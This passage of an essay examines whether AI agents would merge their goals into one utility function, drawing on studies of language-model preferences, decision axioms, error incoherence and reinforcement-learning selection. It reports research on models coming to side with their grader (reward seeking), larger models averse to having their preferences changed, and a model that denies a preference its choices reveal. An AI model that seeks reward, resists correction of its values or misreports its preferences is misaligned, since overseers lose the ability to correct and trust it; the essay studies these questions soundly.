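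Mazeika and colleagues also derived exchange rates between goods, and estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they compared only single goods, not mixtures of goods, so the results don't show whether a model adds up its goals as the teacher did or would prefer a plan that gives every goal a share.

These results also don't show what reflection does to preferences, because the models answered with a single letter and had no chance to reason. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the models may have absorbed a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes from human writing without working one out themselves.

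In one respect, the larger models looked less like ideal maximizers. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that a hyperbolic curve described larger models' answers better than an exponential one. People often discount this way too. Under a hyperbolic curve, a sum due in t months might be worth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1t) of its face value. Someone with this curve takes $1,000 today over $1,050 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $955 to her now. But she prefers $1,050 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, so if she made that choice now, she would want to reverse it a year later.

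### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these preferences depend on how the question is put. They questioned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, with the question rephrased, and with the question placed in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

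This answers only part of the criticism, because a strong correlation over hundreds of outcomes is compatible with many reversals between outcomes of similar value. The correlation can be strong because a model will rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak however the question is worded. The inconsistent prices that LessWrong readers gave in 2024 concerned money, IQ points and chatbots, where no answer is obvious. Mazeika and colleagues also mention a larger shift, in which a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, although its choices imply that it does. If a person did this, we would usually take her considered denial as a better guide than her choices to what she would endorse on reflection.

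The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and the utilities fit better once they average over both orders. But a model with a preferential gap, like Thornley's owner of a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, might behave the same way. An experimenter could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by adding a dollar to one option and checking whether the model then chose it in both positions.

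### Tests of the axioms

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on choices between investment portfolios. The models largely satisfied the axioms it measured. None violated stochastic dominance, whereas more than half of the subjects in the main Bonn experiment did. When two portfolios were identical, many models favoured one position on the list, but this made no difference to the portfolio they got.

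The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that a third option should not change the ranking of the first two. The models with the strongest position bias also broke this rule most. Some violations may therefore have occurred because adding an option changed the positions of the others, which would make them more like slips of attention than expressions of the models' values.

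Allais's gambles are harder to interpret. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which develops a consistency test for people and language models, points out that the usual answers need not violate independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained them in 1986 by incomplete preferences. If a person's utilities are indeterminate, she may have no preference within either pair, so she can pick Gamble 1 from the first and Gamble 4 from the second without contradicting herself. A language model that gives the same answers might be rejecting independence, or it might have no settled preference within either pair.

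A model might also be repeating what people usually say. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem by asking models to bid for the St Petersburg gamble and then changing the structure of the decision. Suppose a model bids $20. It may value each extra dollar less than the last, or it may have read that people bid about that much. Now suppose the game ends after ten tosses and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. The gamble's expected value is then only $10, so a model that still bids $20 is probably repeating a number it has read.

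The closest counterpart to the Ohio and Bonn experiments would let a model revise its own conflicting answers. The experimenter would need to include opposite rules, as in Ohio, because a chatbot trained to be agreeable might accept any rule. She would also need to check whether the correction lasted. People usually remember changing their minds, but a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Unless the developer retrains the model or gives it a memory, it will start the next conversation with its old preferences.

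### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. It splits the model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average.

| The model's answers | Average squared error | Squared bias | Variance | Share due to variance |
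|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 half the time, 100 half the time | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 80 half the time, 120 half the time | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100% |

They call the last column error-incoherence. It would be close to 0 for a model that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal and close to 1 for a model whose failures served no goal.

Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the long attempts, though they were about as accurate as the short ones.

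When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but one. Thinking longer therefore doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. An attempt may instead run long because it has already gone wrong.

In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

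Error-incoherence is different from incoherence as the axioms define it. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences will score high on error-incoherence if its estimates are noisy, and an agent with circular preferences will score low if it repeats the same cycle every time. The results count against the prediction that capable models will fail mainly by pursuing a wrong goal efficiently. They are weaker evidence about what a model would want on reflection, because the experimenters chose the right answer for each main task. Hägele and colleagues also warn that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

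### Changing one's own motives

Alterman spent years trying not to want love and art for their own sake, and failed. An AI agent with access to its own training might succeed. Mazeika and colleagues changed a small model's preferences by training it on about 10,000 questions with answers from a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

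This removes an obstacle to combining goals, but gives the agent no reason to combine them. An agent that wanted to keep three goals separate could use the same method to protect them from change. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to large reversals. An agent with this aversion would probably resist any change that made something it valued less important. It might accept exchange rates between its goals if they left each goal as important as before.

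### Needs that resist becoming means

People need sleep, company and rest, and they suffer if they treat these only as aids to their work. An AI agent can run without these, so it would probably find a single overriding goal easier to sustain. Human burnout is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would give up such a goal.

But if Greenberg is right, Alterman got into trouble because he valued dancing for itself and had left it out of his stated goal. An agent without a body could make the same mistake about its own values. It would lack the warning that Alterman eventually got, so it could pursue an incomplete goal for much longer.

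### The cost of calculation

Comparing 500 outcomes two at a time takes 124,750 comparisons. A person who made one every ten seconds would need about 43 eight-hour days, and would have forgotten her early answers by the end. A computer can store every answer and search for circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fast computation should therefore make an AI agent's preferences more consistent than a person's, at least when its options are well defined. Exact maximization will still be impossible, because an agent acting in the world faces far more possible futures than any computer can list.

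People may simplify their values partly because they can reason with only a few principles at once. An agent that can easily apply ten thousand exceptions has less need to replace them with one rule. So the same ability to calculate that favours consistent preferences could also help an agent keep many goals.

### Approval and punishment

Friends and colleagues restrain people who take one idea too far by no longer returning their calls, refusing to lend them money or telling them the plan is mad. Bankman-Fried's wealth protected him from some of this. Brennan thinks groups without outside friends are more likely to go wrong. An AI agent working alone might meet no such resistance, which would make it easier for the agent to act on extreme conclusions.

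Developers can be stricter with a model than friends can be with a person, however, because they can retrain it or shut it down. If they penalize plans that sacrifice everything to one aim, training will favour moderate behaviour. The model might come to value several things, or it might only learn which plans its developers dislike. Rewarding people for moderation can also have either effect, but people usually have some values of their own before anyone starts rewarding them for it.

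Social pressure can also push people toward maximizing expected utility, because some communities admire people who live by a simple principle. An AI agent with no audience would lack the motive to win such admiration.

### What training selects

Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to decide which goals the model should have for this process to change them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

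change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their scores, the share that mention the grader rises to about 23 per cent after one round and about 61 per cent after ten. A trait can spread this way without causing the higher scores, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and found that their estimates closely matched what happened in real training runs.

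*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer has 10,000 rounds of training to use, spreading them over more environments leaves fewer rounds for learning the strategies specific to each one. A general strategy can still be practised in all 10,000 rounds, assuming that practice in one environment helps equally in all the others.

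| Number of environments | Practice for a trick that works in only one | Practice for a strategy that works in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 100 | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 1,000 | 10 rounds | 10,000 rounds |

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explores the same idea with a mathematical toy model. It compares answers in which a model reasons about how to earn reward with answers in which it just does the task. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do, then a wide enough variety of environments makes it dominant even if it starts out very rare. The essay warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that a model that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at the task itself. A commenter adds that arithmetic also works in almost every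 environment without being a goal.

That comment matters for goal aggregation because a strategy that works everywhere could be seeking reward. A model that cares about its score can treat every task as a way to raise it, so training could produce something like value systematization without any reflection. The strategy could also be checking one's work, which is compatible with any number of goals.

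The evidence that this happens is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test in which they teach a model that its grader and another authority prefer different things, then track which one the model sides with at different stages of training. They found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be correct.

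Training that switches between objectives could also give a model several goals. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three possible results: a generalist, a model that follows different policies in different settings, and a model that keeps replacing one strategy with another. The result depends partly on how easily the model can tell the settings apart. A model with a separate policy for each setting would resemble Wise with her separate budgets, except that she chose the arrangement and can explain it.

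The AI a developer gets may not have anything as tidy as a list of goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts as a motivation even the rule that an opening bracket in code needs a closing one, because the rule helps predict what a model will do. A model can have thousands of such habits without anyone having to weigh them against one another.

### Many copies of one agent

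A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, which changes the case for accepting long shots. If 10,000 copies independently take WIT's gamble, a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining a million, and share the results, they can expect about ten wins, and the chance that none of them wins is about 1 in 22,000. Monton's main reason for ignoring small probabilities is that we live only once, and this reason is much weaker for such a group.

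This holds only if the gambles are independent. Copies of one model tend to share its mistaken beliefs, so if one of them overrates a gamble, the rest probably will too. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged several answers from one model. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E but didn't change the bias. In the middle row of the table above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 100 to 10, but the squared bias would still be 100. One person with Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk can ruin a company, but a widely used model with that attitude could make the same bad bet in many places at once.

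If an AI agent's copies spend from one fund, their owner also has a reason to make their exchange rates between goals consistent. Like Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, she could give them all the same price for a life. Alternatively, she could assign each copy one goal and a budget, as Open Philanthropy did with its worldviews, so that no copy has to weigh every goal.

### The argument from evolved values

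Some writers doubt that intelligent agents tend towards a single utility function. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod (2023) calls an agent strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function. Humans and other animals aren't like this, and DragonGod thinks powerful AI systems probably won't be either, but describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

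The main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. Fear helped animals survive, play helped them explore, and friendship helped them cooperate. Yet mammals seem to value many of these things for themselves, not just as means to having descendants. DragonGod concludes that training an AI system for one objective will probably also give it many values, each of which influences its decisions in the situations where it proved useful.

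This argument is fairly strong about the values an agent starts with but weaker about how reflection would change them, because evolution gave people their many values long before anyone had heard of the axioms. The comparison is also imperfect. Early mammals had no idea what genes were, so they could not have had the goal of spreading them, but language models have read about training, graders and reward, so they could come to pursue what training selects for.

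One person who replied to DragonGod accepts most of this picture but expects reflection to change it. In this person's view, agents will resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about. But they won't need or want to become utility maximizers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves in ways that go against their present values. This is close to Grace's view that coherence exerts a force, but usually a modest one.

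Another commenter thinks humans are a misleading example because they are only a stage in a longer process. On this view, evolution made people just clever enough to build a civilization and hasn't had time since then to make them consistent. The quickest way to get a more coherent agent is for people to build one. If this is right, the absence of strongly coherent animals shows only that evolution hasn't produced any.

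DragonGod answered by asking whether the commenter would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer with a simple utility function. Most people would probably refuse, and they would be right to if the function left out things they loved. But this pill would both make people maximizers and simplify what they value. A pill that kept everything a person valued and only removed her circular preferences would be much more tempting, although she might still worry about who had decided how to weigh her values against each other.

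Another reply is that an agent can build a maximizer without becoming one. People with changeable, conflicting values are already building AI systems. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer directly, because capable systems come from a search process such as training. The critic answered that one could put a mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. This would be inefficient, and a bad idea for most goals, but it seems possible. So even if reflective agents usually keep several goals, some could still create an agent with only one.

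### Two readings of the human evidence

One explanation for the human record is that people lack the ability to combine their goals. They lose track of their answers, get tired, and can't rewrite their desires. The LessWrong readers whose prices for chatbots differed by a factor of 40 hadn't intended the difference, and most hadn't noticed it. Nearly all the subjects in Bonn who chose a plainly worse gamble would presumably have avoided it if the options had been displayed more simply. If this explanation is right, an agent with better memory, easier calculation and control over its own motives would succeed where people failed.

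The other reading is that people who reflect on several goals have good reasons to keep them separate. Karnofsky could do the arithmetic that compares hens with children, but he did not let it settle the budget because he had no idea how much a hen's suffering should count relative to a child's life. A more capable agent would know more about what hens feel, which might narrow the range of reasonable weights. But if no fact determines the right weight, more knowledge would not produce a single number. A goal without an upper limit could also dominate the agent's whole sum. And an agent that works for many people who disagree would have a reason like GiveWell's not to impose one set of weights on all of them.

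The first reading predicts that more capable people will come closer to a single utility function. There is little evidence for this. In the online experiment on independence, people who did better on trick questions were less attached to the axiom, and philosophers who specialize in risk still disagree about fanaticism. However, future AI systems may differ from the most capable people far more than those people differ from one another, so a trend too weak to see among humans could still matter.

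Both readings can be right about different failures. Better memory would remove most circular preferences that result from carelessness. It would do less for someone who can list everything at stake for her children and for a group of strangers, but still can't say how much of one she would give up for the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, which fits the first reading, but every model had to answer "A" or "B". Researchers could let models decline to rank two outcomes, then improve one outcome slightly and ask again. This could show whether abler models have fewer gaps in their preferences or only choose more readily when they have to answer.
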